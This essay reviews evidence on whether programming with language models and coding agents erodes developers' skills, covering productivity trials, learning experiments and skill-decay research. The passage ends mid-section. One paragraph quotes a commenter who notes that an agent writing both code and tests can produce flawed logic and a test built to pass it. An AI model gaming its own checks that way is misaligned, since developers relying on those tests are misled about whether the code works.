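# Does programming with language models weaken or strengthen developers' organisation, documentation and higher-level reasoning?

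## The two claims and what would test them

Software developers now have language models write much of their code, and they disagree about what this does to them. Some think that developers who stop writing code lose the skill of writing it, and in time the judgement that grew out of it. Others reply that directing a model pushes developers to write documentation, state rules explicitly and plan before they build, which good engineers always recommended but busy ones skipped. Much of the argument rests on personal experience, and the two sides are often talking about different things.

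### What developers do and what they hand over

Writing code is only part of a programmer's job. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) asked professional engineers about six core tasks: designing, writing code, refactoring (reorganising existing code without changing its behaviour), reviewing code, testing, and debugging (tracing a fault back to its cause). Documenting is also part of the job, since whoever changes the code later will want to know how it works and why. The biggest design question is usually the architecture, which is how a software system is divided into parts and which parts may depend on which. In an online shop, for instance, the code that draws the product page probably shouldn't access the database directly, because then a change in how the shop stores its data can break the page.

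A coding assistant is a language model that suggests, explains or writes code when a developer asks. It might finish a half-typed line or answer a question in a chat window, and the developer decides what to keep. A coding agent carries out a whole programming task by reading files, editing them and running commands. Simon Willison, a developer and blogger, defines agents by a loop in which the model writes code and tools then compile, run or test it. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) describes a routine in which the developer states a task and the agent works through the project's files and tests until it finishes or hits an obstacle that needs a person. Developers usually see each piece of an assistant's code as it arrives, but they may first see an agent's work as a finished change across a dozen files, and may not read it.

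Delegation, meaning having the model write the code, covers a wide range of practices. Developers who work with agents hand over many execution decisions (choices about how to carry out the plan, such as which files to change or what code to write). They vary in how many planning decisions (choices about what to build, which approach to take or what counts as finished) they also hand over.

JetBrains, which sells programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers for *AI Coding Agents* (2026). Between May and July 2026, 90% of them used agents at work at least weekly, and 68% did so daily.

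Agents have also led developers to write a new kind of document, the context file. An agent starts each session with no memory of the project, so it begins by reading this text file, which has a name such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) compares one part of the file to a map and another to a rulebook. The map consists of path claims, which state that a named file or folder exists in the project. The rulebook consists of dependency rules, which state that one part of the system must not use, or may use only, a given part or library. A rule in a text file has no effect if everyone ignores it. An automatic check is a program that reports when code breaks a rule, such as a test, a type checker (which catches data of the wrong kind) or an import checker (which catches forbidden dependencies).

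### The claim that delegation erodes skill

The strongest form of the erosion claim is that the developers who delegate most to agents gradually lose the ability to judge code, which they need in order to delegate safely. On this view, developers learn to judge code by writing and repairing it. Agents take over the writing and much of the repairing, but somebody still has to judge what the agents produce.

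In *My AI workflow seems to be the opposite of what the industry is encouraging*, the web developer Lars Faye (2026) reports that whenever he let the model do the coding and kept only the planning and review, he noticed "the atrophy of my critical thinking" within the week, and the project felt like one he had inherited. He argues that a plan in ordinary language never gets specific enough, whereas working in code forces a developer to think about security, performance and maintenance. He adds that the problems with a plan often show only once the software starts to take shape. He now has the model draft the plan and writes about half of the code by hand, which is the reverse of the usual advice. A month later, in *Agentic Coding is a Trap* (2026), he argued more generally that full reliance on agents erodes the critical thinking and debugging skills needed to supervise them.

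Anthropic, which makes the agent Claude Code, has conceded the difficulty. *What We Lose When Coding Becomes Reviewing* (pickles.news, 2026) quotes a research note in which the company calls it the "paradox of supervision": "supervising Claude requires the very coding skills that may atrophy from AI overuse." This is a notable admission from a vendor, though "may" leaves open how much atrophy there is.

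In *Agentic Skill Decay* (2026), Addy Osmani attributes most of his engineering judgement to thousands of small repetitions: debugging failures, reviewing other people's code, and living with designs that looked good until a real system exposed their flaws. An agent can finish a task without giving the developer any of that practice. In *AI Has No Wisdom and Neither Will You* (2026), Alexandru Nedelcu adds that this judgement is hard to turn into a list of rules, because everything depends on context and a bad architecture may take months or years to show its effects. If he is right, written rules are a poor substitute for the experience they summarise. Both writers say that much of the learning comes from debugging, which is also one of the most common uses of AI. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 61% of developers using AI reported using it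 for debugging, and 67% used it to generate code in areas they already knew.

Erosion can mean skill decay, where someone loses an ability through lack of use, or a failure of skill formation, where someone never gains the ability, perhaps because they delegated the work. The software engineer Jarett Malouf (2026), in *Stack Underflow*, worries about forgetting how to do the work he now manages, but he expects engineers with a decade or more of experience to keep their edge. He is far gloomier about students who delegate their coursework. The claim also concerns a particular way of working. Vicki Boykis (2026) calls code generation "antithetical to skill retention" in its default mode, but thinks deliberate use is possible with extra effort.

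### The claim that delegation imposes discipline

The opposing view, the discipline claim, is that heavy users of agents have a daily reason to document, set rules and settle the design in advance, and that handing over the details frees them to think about the system as a whole. A human team can get by with few written rules because its members remember past decisions and can ask each other about them. An agent starts every session without this knowledge and will guess at whatever the team has left unwritten.

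Steve Krenzel makes the case from his team's practice in *AI Is Forcing Us To Write Good Code*, a December 2025 post for the company Logic. Thorough tests, clear documentation and small modules were "always optional", he writes, and were usually cut when time was short. He argues that agents need them because agents are bad at cleaning up their own messes later. His team now requires tests that exercise 100% of its code. It also keeps files small and names them by purpose so that the model can navigate the code.

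The engineer Luca Palmieri writes in *Can agentic coding raise the quality bar?* that stricter types, better test coverage and new kinds of static analysis (checking code without running it) were always nice to have, but rarely worth taking someone off other work. Palmieri reports that an agent can now do these small clean-ups easily, and that each one makes later mistakes easier to catch, whether a person or an agent makes them. Another engineer, in *Maintainability sensors for coding agents*, describes setting limits on the length of files and functions and on the number of arguments a function takes, which the checking tool supported but left off by default. The engineer also rewrote some of the tool's error messages to include instructions for the agent on how to fix the problem.

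This evidence counts against the picture of developers passively accepting whatever a model gives them, but it is strongest on tests, types and rules and weakest on developers' reasoning. Krenzel and Palmieri describe changes to projects and to the way teams run them, but neither measures what he can now do that he couldn't before. On abstraction, Osmani (2026) wrote in *The Factory Model* in February that it feels as if the "level of abstraction changed again", though six months later he warned of skill decay. Faye has also written that learning to delegate "can hone critical thinking". Such gains are compatible with skill decay, since a developer could get better at specifying work and worse at debugging it in the same year.

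### Files, habits and ability

Either claim may be about the files in a project, the developer's habits, or the developer's ability. Evidence about one of these is often weak evidence about the others.

Suppose Ana asks an agent to add refunds to an online shop and document the work. The agent produces a clear guide to the payment system, a dependency rule for the context file and forty tests. She glances at the summary and accepts everything. The project is now better documented, but Ana has learned nothing about refunds. Ben gets the same task and uses the same agent, but a customer receives a refund twice, and he spends the afternoon finding out why. He learns that a network failure can make the shop send the same request again, and that each request needs a unique number so that the bank can recognise a repeat. He fixes one line and writes nothing down, so anyone who compared the two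 projects' files would rate Ana's higher.

Her forty tests may not be worth much either. In the discussion of *AI is forcing us to write good code* (2025), a commenter called KurSix pointed out that an agent that writes both the code and the tests can write flawed logic and then a test that the flawed logic passes.

Habits sit somewhere in between. If Ana writes a careful plan before every task, her behaviour has changed, and the planning may well exercise her judgement. It may also be a routine that she drops as soon as the agent works without it. An exchange between Faye and a critic concerned this sort of difference. MPT Solutions' *Agentic Coding Isn't the Trap. Supervising From Your Head Is* (2026) recommends tests, automatic hooks and logs of past mistakes as the remedy for atrophy, whereas Faye recommends periodic abstinence from the tools. The tests, hooks and logs protect the project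 when a developer has forgotten something, but they do not obviously stop the forgetting. In a later note, the critic concedes that the two remedies are probably complementary.

Performance with the tool must also be distinguished from performance without it. Osmani, in *Skill Atrophy*, makes the usual comparison with pilots whose manual flying degrades when they rely on the autopilot. A developer with an agent may deliver more and better software than ever, and still be slower and less confident when the agent is unavailable. If the agent is rarely unavailable, this hardly matters, unless supervising an agent also draws on the unaided skill. If developers need to be able to debug in order to notice that an agent has misdiagnosed a bug, then losing that skill will also harm their work with the agent, probably through missed faults that show up late.

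### Why developers' own reports settle little

There is reason to distrust developers' own accounts of how AI affects their skills. The best-known evidence is a randomised trial in which developers misjudged its effect on their speed, which ought to be easier to judge. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, which was run for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. The developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24% and afterwards believed it had shortened them by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

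The 19% figure from Becker and colleagues' trial comes from the developers' own records of how long each task took, not from independent timing. So the trial does not show that developers are unreliable at reporting how long they worked. They misjudged how long the same work would have taken without AI, a comparison that random assignment supplied. Anyone who writes "my debugging has got worse since I started using agents" or "I plan far more than I would have" is making the same type of judgement, without recorded times to help.

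The 19% slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor with the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and to large, mature projects that the developers already knew well. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Michels and colleagues conjecture that gains are real on new code but shrink or reverse on mature code. This would explain much of the disagreement among studies, but they found no study designed to test it.

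METR's second experiment, which began in August 2025, points towards a speed-up. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for developers returning from the first study and by 4% for new recruits. Both confidence intervals range from a clear speed-up to a 9% slowdown. METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speed-up, because 30% to 50% of developers held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. It thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year before.

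People's impressions are much higher than these estimates. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported increase in the value of their work was smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public output from two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the increase.

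Developers' testimony is still useful. Krenzel says his team requires full test coverage, which anyone with access to the project could check. Faye's statement that his critical thinking was fading is sincere evidence of how the work felt to him. Vella and Blincoe found that 82% of their participants reported spending less time writing code. This is informative about their habits, even if the amounts are rough, but it doesn't show what those engineers could still do if they had to.

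Each version of the claims needs its own test. For files, researchers can follow a project's history to see whether documents, rules and checks multiplied after developers began using agents, and whether the code complies with them. For habits, they can observe what developers do before and after delegating, and whether developers still plan when they don't need to for an agent. For ability, the cleanest test assigns developers at random to work with or without AI for a period, then gives everyone the same debugging or design problems to solve without it. Anthropic has run a short experiment of this kind on learning. Running one over months would be much harder, because METR found that a growing share of developers refused to do even half of their work without AI. One METR participant compared going back to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Developers who feel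 that way may still be able to work well without AI, so a survey of their preferences can't measure their ability.

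## How delegating code affects the learning of new skills

Developers regularly have to learn something new, such as a language, a company's internal system or a library (a collection of ready-made code that other programs can use). They usually learn by trying something, seeing it fail and working out why. The main argument that delegating code to a model harms this learning is that it removes most of the failures, because the model's code often runs the first time and leaves the developer nothing to work out.

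Trio is a Python library for asynchronous programming, in which a program carries on with other work while it waits for something slow, such as a reply over the network. Some of Trio's functions can pause partway, and a developer has to write "await" before calling one. If she forgets, the function never runs and Python prints a warning. She may lose ten minutes to this, but she learns that calling such a function only prepares it to run. If a model had written the line, it would have included "await", and she would have had no reason to wonder about it.

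Research on learning gives this argument some support. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026) summarises earlier findings that people often remember material better when they have to produce and recall it themselves than when they practise in conditions that maximise immediate performance. However, many errors are typing slips from which programmers learn little, and a model that removes those may leave more time for the instructive ones.

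Learners also have to persist with an error to learn from it. Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI help improved participants' results while they had it, but once it was removed they did significantly worse and were more likely to give up. Liu suggests that people come to expect immediate answers. If the same happens in programming, learners who delegate code would meet fewer errors and give up on more of the ones they do meet.

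### An experiment with 52 developers

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran an experiment for Anthropic on how AI affects learning. They recruited 52 developers who used Python at least once a week but had never used the Trio library, and randomly assigned half of them to work with an AI assistant. The assistant was a GPT-4o chat window beside the code. It had access to the participant's code and could produce a complete, correct answer to either of the two tasks on request. Both groups had written instructions and could search the web.

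Participants had at most 35 minutes for two tasks: writing a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and writing a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI. It covered seven Trio concepts and tested debugging, reading code and understanding the ideas behind the library. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the researchers told participants about the quiz in advance but encouraged them to work as fast as they could.

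In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants in the no-AI group used AI anyway, and about a quarter did so in the second pilot despite explicit warnings. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform and checked the screen recordings. Online studies without such checks could easily miss an effect of AI, because people in both groups would be using it.

The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it 67%. The difference is 0.738 standard deviations (p = 0.010, meaning a gap this large would occur in about one experiment in a hundred if AI made no difference). If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the group without AI would outscore a randomly chosen AI user about 70% of the time. With 26 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.2 and 1.3 standard deviations.

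The widest gap was on debugging, as the argument about errors would predict. The median participant without AI ran into three errors, and the median AI user ran into one. Of the twelve people who finished both tasks without an error, only two worked without AI. Errors in the no-AI group also more often concerned Trio itself, such as the missing "await", and the quiz covered the same concepts. However, the breakdown by question type was exploratory, and Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned access to AI, not the number of errors, so something else that AI changed, such as time spent writing code, could account for part of the gap.

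Participants who used AI finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.391), although all of them completed the second task and four people without AI did not. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. In the last pilot, with 20 people, the AI group had been clearly faster, but many people without AI had got stuck on ordinary Python syntax. Shen and Tamkin added hints on that syntax for the main study, and the speed advantage shrank.

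The blogger Sean Goedecke objects that the average understates the speed-up from AI, because many AI users retyped the model's code by hand instead of pasting it. He points out that without those people, AI users were 25% faster. Excluding people based on how they behaved during the study weakens the comparison, but he is probably right that the study is poor evidence against a speed-up for anyone who pastes code or uses an agent. He also notes that the retypers scored as low on the quiz as the pasters. Typing out the code evidently taught them little, so whatever practice teaches must come from deciding what to write and finding out why it fails.

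### Six ways of using the assistant

From the screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted 24 of the 26 AI users into six patterns.

| Pattern | What participants did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative AI debugging | Repeatedly had the assistant fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Progressive AI reliance | Began with a question or two, then handed over all the writing | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
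| AI delegation | Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Hybrid code-explanation | Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Generation-then-comprehension | Had the assistant write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 33%, and the twelve in the last three about 69%. The higher average is close to that of the group without AI, so people who used the assistant to understand Trio seem to have learned roughly as much as people who worked without it. The two who scored 86% are too few to show that AI helped anyone learn more. They are still interesting because they delegated the code, as the 39% group did, and differed mainly in asking about it afterwards.

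Participants chose their own pattern, so the table is weak evidence for recommending one over another. Someone who already understands asynchronous programming well can ask sharp conceptual questions, and would probably do well on the quiz with or without the answers. Someone who starts out lost may, for that reason, paste one error after another into the chat, take 31 minutes and score 24%. The groups are also so small that one unusual person could move an average by several points. Anthropic says explicitly that this part of the analysis does not establish a causal link. To establish one, researchers would have to randomly assign people to ask for explanations or to delegate.

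The recordings do help explain the average loss, because they show that the AI users were fairly inquisitive. They asked for explanations 79 times and for code 51 times, and only four of the 25 whose recordings survived asked only for code. Shen and Tamkin infer that the gap would have been larger if everyone had simply delegated. This seems likely, but the inference relies on the same patterns of use, which participants chose for themselves.

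### How far the result reaches

Anthropic calls the participants "mostly junior", and press coverage has repeated the description. But the paper's table lists 29 of the 52 as having seven or more years of coding experience and only four as having three years or fewer. Years of coding can include university and hobbies, so some of the 29 may well hold junior posts, but none of them was learning to program. The study is therefore better evidence about experienced programmers learning a new library than about beginners. AI users scored lower at every level of experience, but the lowest level had only four people, too few to show much.

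The gap in quiz scores is also slightly smaller than the headline figure. Shen and Tamkin report a gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz and call it 17%, but 4.15 out of 27 is a little over 15%. In the description of Anthropic's own chart, the group without AI scored about 65%, which fits the smaller gap, although the accompanying text gives 67%. The notes for the paper's 1 February 2026 revision list only fixes to a link and to typing errors in the table of participants, not a change to this figure. The difference doesn't affect the argument, but "about 15 percentage points" is probably the more accurate figure to quote.

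A more serious limit is that participants took the quiz immediately after the tasks. People forget much of what they have just learned, so the 15-point gap could widen, stay the same or disappear by the next month. The quiz also left out writing code, because Shen and Tamkin wanted to keep syntax errors from affecting the scores. They argued that a developer can easily fix such errors by searching or asking an AI. This is reasonable for measuring the skills needed to check a model's work, but the quiz did not test whether the AI users could write a new Trio program as well as the others.

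Finally, participants used a chat assistant, whereas by mid-2026 most professionals were working with agents. Shen and Tamkin expected agents to harm learning more, because they require even less human participation. Later in 2026, other researchers addressed two of these gaps by studying the use of an agent and the delay before the test.

### What happens with an agent, and after a delay

In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a website for a game like noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. Some worked with an agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only general help with syntax, in snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write the program themselves or adapt the snippets. Afterwards, everyone answered twelve questions about their own code, seeing only the fragments included in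 a question. For example, they had to recognise which functions their program contained, or say what would happen if a certain line changed.

The agent users built a more accurate game in less time, but they understood it much less well, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. This gap is at least as large as the one on the Trio quiz, even though the comparison group also had some AI help. But Shen and Tamkin tested knowledge of a library that people could use in their next project, whereas Balepur and colleagues asked about one program. A student may not understand her own game well and still have learned a good deal about building websites.

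Students then had 20 minutes to extend their game without the agent, adding a reset button and a new way to win. Those who had used the agent earlier did about as well as the others, or slightly better, but they started from better code. Once Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the first version, the former agent users did worse. In practice, a team that delegates gets both the better code and the weaker understanding, and in this small extension the two effects roughly cancelled out.

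Students' scores again varied with their working habits, which they had again chosen themselves. In about four out of five prompts, they copied or restated the assignment's requirements. Those who translated the requirements into programming terms got 74% of the questions right, compared with 65% for those who copied them. Students who approved changes file by file got 78%, compared with 62% for those who accepted changes by sending the next prompt, but the careful reviewers had known more about web programming beforehand. Even these careful reviewers scored below the chatbot group's average. On this evidence, students learned less about the code by reviewing an agent's work than they would have by writing it themselves.

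Bergh and Vassar tested memory after a delay. They gave 55 students early in a computer science degree three short programming problems in C, to solve with either ChatGPT or Google search with its AI features turned off. The ChatGPT users scored 89% on the problems and the Google users 69%. But on ten questions about the work immediately afterwards, the ChatGPT users scored 41% and the Google users 53%. After 48 hours, the scores were 39% and 52%.

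So the ChatGPT users remembered less because they had learned less from the start, not because they forgot faster. Two days later, 41% of them could not recall any part of a line of code they had submitted, compared with one person in the other group. They had also spent less time on the problems, about 16 minutes compared with 24. Part of the gap may come from this shorter practice. If so, students might make up some of it by spending the saved time on more problems.

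The test partly measured memory for the particular solutions, which a programmer can forget without losing the ability to program. Two days is also a short delay. Bergh and Vassar cite an earlier experiment with Python beginners, in which AI improved performance but had no significant effect on retention, either immediately or a week later. The evidence from delayed tests is therefore limited and mixed.

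All three experiments used models that are old by the standards of late 2026. A stronger model would leave users with even fewer errors to fix, so they should learn even less if fixing errors helps them learn. It might also explain things better, and the experiments don't show which effect would be larger.

### Courses that found no loss, and a study that found a gain

So far, average exam results in courses that allow AI mostly don't show that it reliably prevents people from learning to program. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies with 1,069 learners, mostly university students. Overall, learners with AI did 0.14 standard deviations better than those without, but the margin of error ran from a moderate loss to a moderate gain. The result depended heavily on whether learners could still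 use AI in the exam. They were 0.76 standard deviations ahead when they could and 0.06 behind when they couldn't, and the latter is indistinguishable from no effect.

The advantage of 0.76 measures what students can do with the tool, not what they have learned. The difference of 0.06 is more informative, but it is an average over very different courses, and its margin of error (from 0.36 behind to 0.24 ahead) doesn't exclude a modest loss. Six of the ten studies did not assign students to AI at random. All ten appeared by the end of 2025, before the experiments with Trio and with agents. In several, teachers may have given students guidance on using AI that developers working to a deadline don't get.

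*Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026) reports on guidance of this sort in an introductory programming course. Students could use AI but had to discuss their code in interviews. On the first exam they scored about 2% higher than students in two earlier semesters, and on the second they were level with one semester and about 2% above the other. None of these differences was statistically significant. The earlier semesters, autumn 2023 and autumn 2024, came after the release of ChatGPT, so some of those students had probably used it too. The comparison shows that a course can openly permit AI without a sharp fall in exam results, but not how the same students would have done without AI.

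If students learn less when they delegate code, teachers who look only at coursework may miss it. Zhang, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in Coding Behavior and Performance Since the Introduction of LLMs*, compared ten semesters of submissions for one unchanged assignment in a cloud computing course at Carnegie Mellon University. After ChatGPT appeared, solutions grew longer and the average change between successive submissions almost tripled, which suggests that students were pasting in generated code. Nearly everyone received full marks both before and after. Scores across all the individual projects fell only slightly, while scores in the team project rose. The course forbade AI in individual projects, so Zhang and colleagues had to infer its use from the code, and they had no AI-free exam to check what students knew.

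*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of mathematics students, included supervised tests. Since ChatGPT's release, students have done worse on word problems, which AI can easily solve for them, when supervised, and apparently better when unsupervised. Because the study compares different years, other changes over that time could partly explain the results, though they would have to affect the problems AI can easily solve in particular.

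*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) tracks 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025, a longer period than any of these courses covered. Yao could not observe AI use, so he looked for signs of it: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick rounds of debugging. After ChatGPT's release, ordinary users who showed this pattern more strongly by one standard deviation gained about 18 fewer rating points, a difference of roughly 6% of the average gain. Among users who had also qualified for elite competitions that ban AI, Yao found no significant link. In one of these competitions, recent entrants whose practice had shifted further towards the pattern tended to do better, though this result was borderline (p = 0.055).

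Yao's explanation is that some people let AI replace their practice while others use it to practise better, and that the qualifying rounds filter out the first group. This would fit the split in Shen and Tamkin's table. But choosing easier problems would look much the same in the data as using AI, and the Codeforces contests behind the ratings are unsupervised. The loss among ordinary users is also small and looks more like slower progress than a failure to learn.

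In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) randomly assigned undergraduates to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it with or without AI, then tested them all without AI. Students who had used AI scored higher immediately afterwards, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. The advantage lasted among students who used AI as a tutor but faded among those who had it write for them. Students with AI also spent less time writing and more time reading and looking things up, and they enjoyed the work more.

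The results probably differ from those of the programming experiments because of what the students delegated. They were tested on the essay's topic, so delegating some of the writing gave them more time to read about it. A developer who delegates code that uses Trio hands over the activity through which she would have learned Trio. She could spend the time she saves reading the documentation, and the essay experiment suggests this would help, but few people do so under a deadline.

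### Whether novices will learn enough to supervise AI

The Trio experiment took about an hour, but it has become one of the main pieces of evidence for a worry about whole careers, that novices who rely on AI will never become skilled. *Never-skilling*, in The Next Web, takes its name for this worry from a Perspective article in *Nature Medicine*, led by Duke-NUS Medical School, about trainee doctors who rely on AI during their formative years. The Perspective article also warns of mis-skilling, in which trainees accept an AI's mistake and remember it as fact. A programmer could similarly learn an insecure way of storing passwords from generated code that appears to work.

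In *The Ladder is Missing Rungs*, a talk at a software conference in London, Alasdair Allan (2026) argues that if junior developers delegate finding and fixing faults in their own code, in ten years there may be too few senior developers who can check what the models produce. This would extend Anthropic's paradox of supervision to people who never learned those skills.

The mechanism is plausible, and the wide gap on debugging questions fits it. But a low score after one hour with AI doesn't show that a developer will never learn the skill. Someone who understood nothing of Trio after that hour may have to learn it properly months later, when something breaks that the model can't repair. Never-skilling requires that such problems stop arising, or that people delegate those too for years without serious consequences. Nobody has followed a group of junior developers for long enough to find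 out whether this happens. The doctors' argument is no better supported. Their article relies on learning theory and early signs from other fields, and acknowledges that direct evidence from medical training is lacking.

The closest thing to a test in a profession is a three-month experiment with patent lawyers by Autor and colleagues, which Yao summarises. AI improved the drafts that lawyers wrote with it. In a later task without AI, only the senior lawyers did better than colleagues who had never had it. The juniors showed no average gain, but they produced both more poor work and more good work than the comparison group. Autor and colleagues conclude that AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. If junior developers are similar, an average effect near zero, like the one Maier and colleagues found, could hide considerable harm to some of them.

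People who think the worry is overdone usually reply that learners can ask for explanations instead of finished code. The best evidence for this comes from studies in which researchers, not learners, decided how the assistant would behave. In a high-school mathematics experiment by Bastani and colleagues, described by Yao, students with an ordinary ChatGPT interface got 48% higher grades in practice but 17% lower grades in an exam without AI. Students whose AI tutor gave hints also did better in practice, but their exam grades did not fall. This supports explanation-seeking use much more strongly than the patterns in the Trio study do, though it concerns schoolchildren learning mathematics.

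In *AI Cosmos* (2026), a preregistered experiment, 54 participants learned coding with an unrestricted chatbot, an assistant that could not give complete solutions, or a similarly restricted assistant and a workbench for writing, running and debugging code. The workbench group improved most, among both participants with low initial scores and those with high ones. One would expect this result if people learn from errors they have to fix, because participants could make and fix errors in the workbench. The experiment had no group without AI, so it can only rank ways of using AI.

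It is less certain whether people will choose to learn this way. Anthropic points out that Claude Code and ChatGPT already have learning modes, but a developer has to turn them on. The students in Balepur and colleagues' study recognised that the agent left them with a weaker understanding, but preferred it because it was quick and easy. One said, "I didn't have to think at all." Another asked, "What's the point of learning all this", given that AI could build it. Asking for explanations did not guarantee understanding either. The six students who asked the agent to explain the code scored 64% on the comprehension questions, slightly below those who copied out the requirements. The students who asked may have done so because they were already confused.

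Teaching may help. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) found that brief instruction improved learning-oriented prompting in an introductory programming course, but this habit would still need to make the students better programmers. In *Agentic Education* (2026), 27 people learned to use Claude Code from Claude Code itself, and their average confidence in their skills rose from 2.97 to 3.81 on a five-point scale. They may well have become better at operating an agent, which is a useful skill, but they were rating themselves, and knowing how to set up an agent is different from knowing when its code is wrong.

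Schools and employers can also give people a reason to learn what the model could do for them. The introductory course with code interviews did this, since the interviews would reveal whether a student could explain her program. Yao draws a similar lesson from the programming competitions and cites an MIT committee that suggests letting students use AI freely on assignments if the main assessment forbids it. Most junior developers face no such test at work, so what they have learned is often first tested when the agent can't fix a fault.

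## Whether experienced developers lose skills they no longer use

For an experienced developer who hands her coding to an agent, the question is how fast her existing skill fades. Psychologists have studied skill decay for over a century, mostly with tasks much simpler than programming. There is far less research on developers.

### How fast skills fade

The best-known estimate comes from a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, who pooled 189 data points from 53 articles comparing people's performance at the end of training with that after a period without practice. Within a day of training, people had lost almost nothing (d = -0.01, where d is the change in standard deviations). After more than a year, the loss was about d = -1.4. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person would then do worse than about 92% of people fresh from training.

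*A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) describes the data behind these averages. The tasks included typewriting, a simulated lunar landing, tracking tasks and mazes, and 111 of 178 effects came from artificial laboratory tasks. About half of the data points covered a week or less without practice. Only 2% covered more than a year, so the figure of -1.4 is based on about four data points. A later meta-analysis, limited to work-related training, found smaller losses, with -0.71 after three to six months, the longest gap it covered.

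Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, estimated half-lives from the 1998 results by fitting the curve A(1 − e^(−mt)) to the loss, where t is the number of days without practice, A is the eventual loss and m sets the speed. The half-life was about 48 days for cognitive skills and 106 days for physical ones. On this curve, a cognitive skill suffers half of its eventual loss in seven weeks and nearly all of it within a year, though people may still keep much of the skill after that.

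The 48-day figure shouldn't be read as a forecast for developers. Krakauer fitted the curve to published averages, not individual results, and a curve of that shape always falls fastest at the start. But Tatel points out that in the 1998 data, skills declined faster after 90 days than between 29 and 90 days.

Tatel's own analysis pooled 1,352 effects and included many more gaps of months or years. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month, or roughly one standard deviation a year. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) reports the same rate, and estimates that people lose half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and in speed after about 13 months. Both analyses include only skills that involve movement, such as inserting a breathing tube, so they are weak evidence about debugging.

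Experienced developers might also lose less than the people in these studies, many of whom had only just learned the task. And people usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. In one of the earliest experiments, which Tatel recounts, a psychologist practised typewriting for 50 days, then stopped for more than two years. He lost some of his skill but regained it in less time than he had first needed. If programming is similar, a developer might do badly on her first day without an agent and be much better within a few weeks.

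Most developers haven't stopped practising altogether, either. Krakauer's model allows for this. Let c be a person's competence without the tool, c_max its ceiling, and x the share of steps she hands over. Her competence then changes at the rate

r(1 − x)(c_max − c) − μxc

The first term is the competence she gains from the steps she does herself, and the second is the competence she loses by delegating the others. With Krakauer's default values (r = 1, μ = 1.2, c_max = 1), someone who always delegates half of the steps ends up at about 45% of full competence, and someone who delegates nine tenths ends up at about 8%. In the full model, x, the share of steps she delegates, also rises once her competence drops below a threshold, which can reduce her competence further. People who were well trained before they got the tool can have much more access to it before this happens.

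These percentages follow from parameters that Krakauer chose, and nobody has measured them in developers. Krakauer also assumes that experience offers little protection when a tool hides how it works, as satellite navigation does. A coding agent is hard to classify this way, because its language model is opaque but developers can read the code it writes. Krakauer accordingly expects language models to help people who reconstruct and verify the output and to harm people who simply accept it.

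### Evidence from doctors and accountants

According to research that Krakauer summarises, airline pilots' skill at manual flying depends far more on recent practice than on total experience. Developers with long careers may likewise lose their coding skills if they stop writing code.

The most widely reported study of AI's effect on skills concerns colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues examined records from four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting adenomas, precancerous growths in the bowel. According to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, the doctors had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies and had the system on some days but not others. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, gives the numbers for the 19 doctors. In the three months before the system arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795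 colonoscopies (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they did so in 145 of the 648 they performed without AI (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

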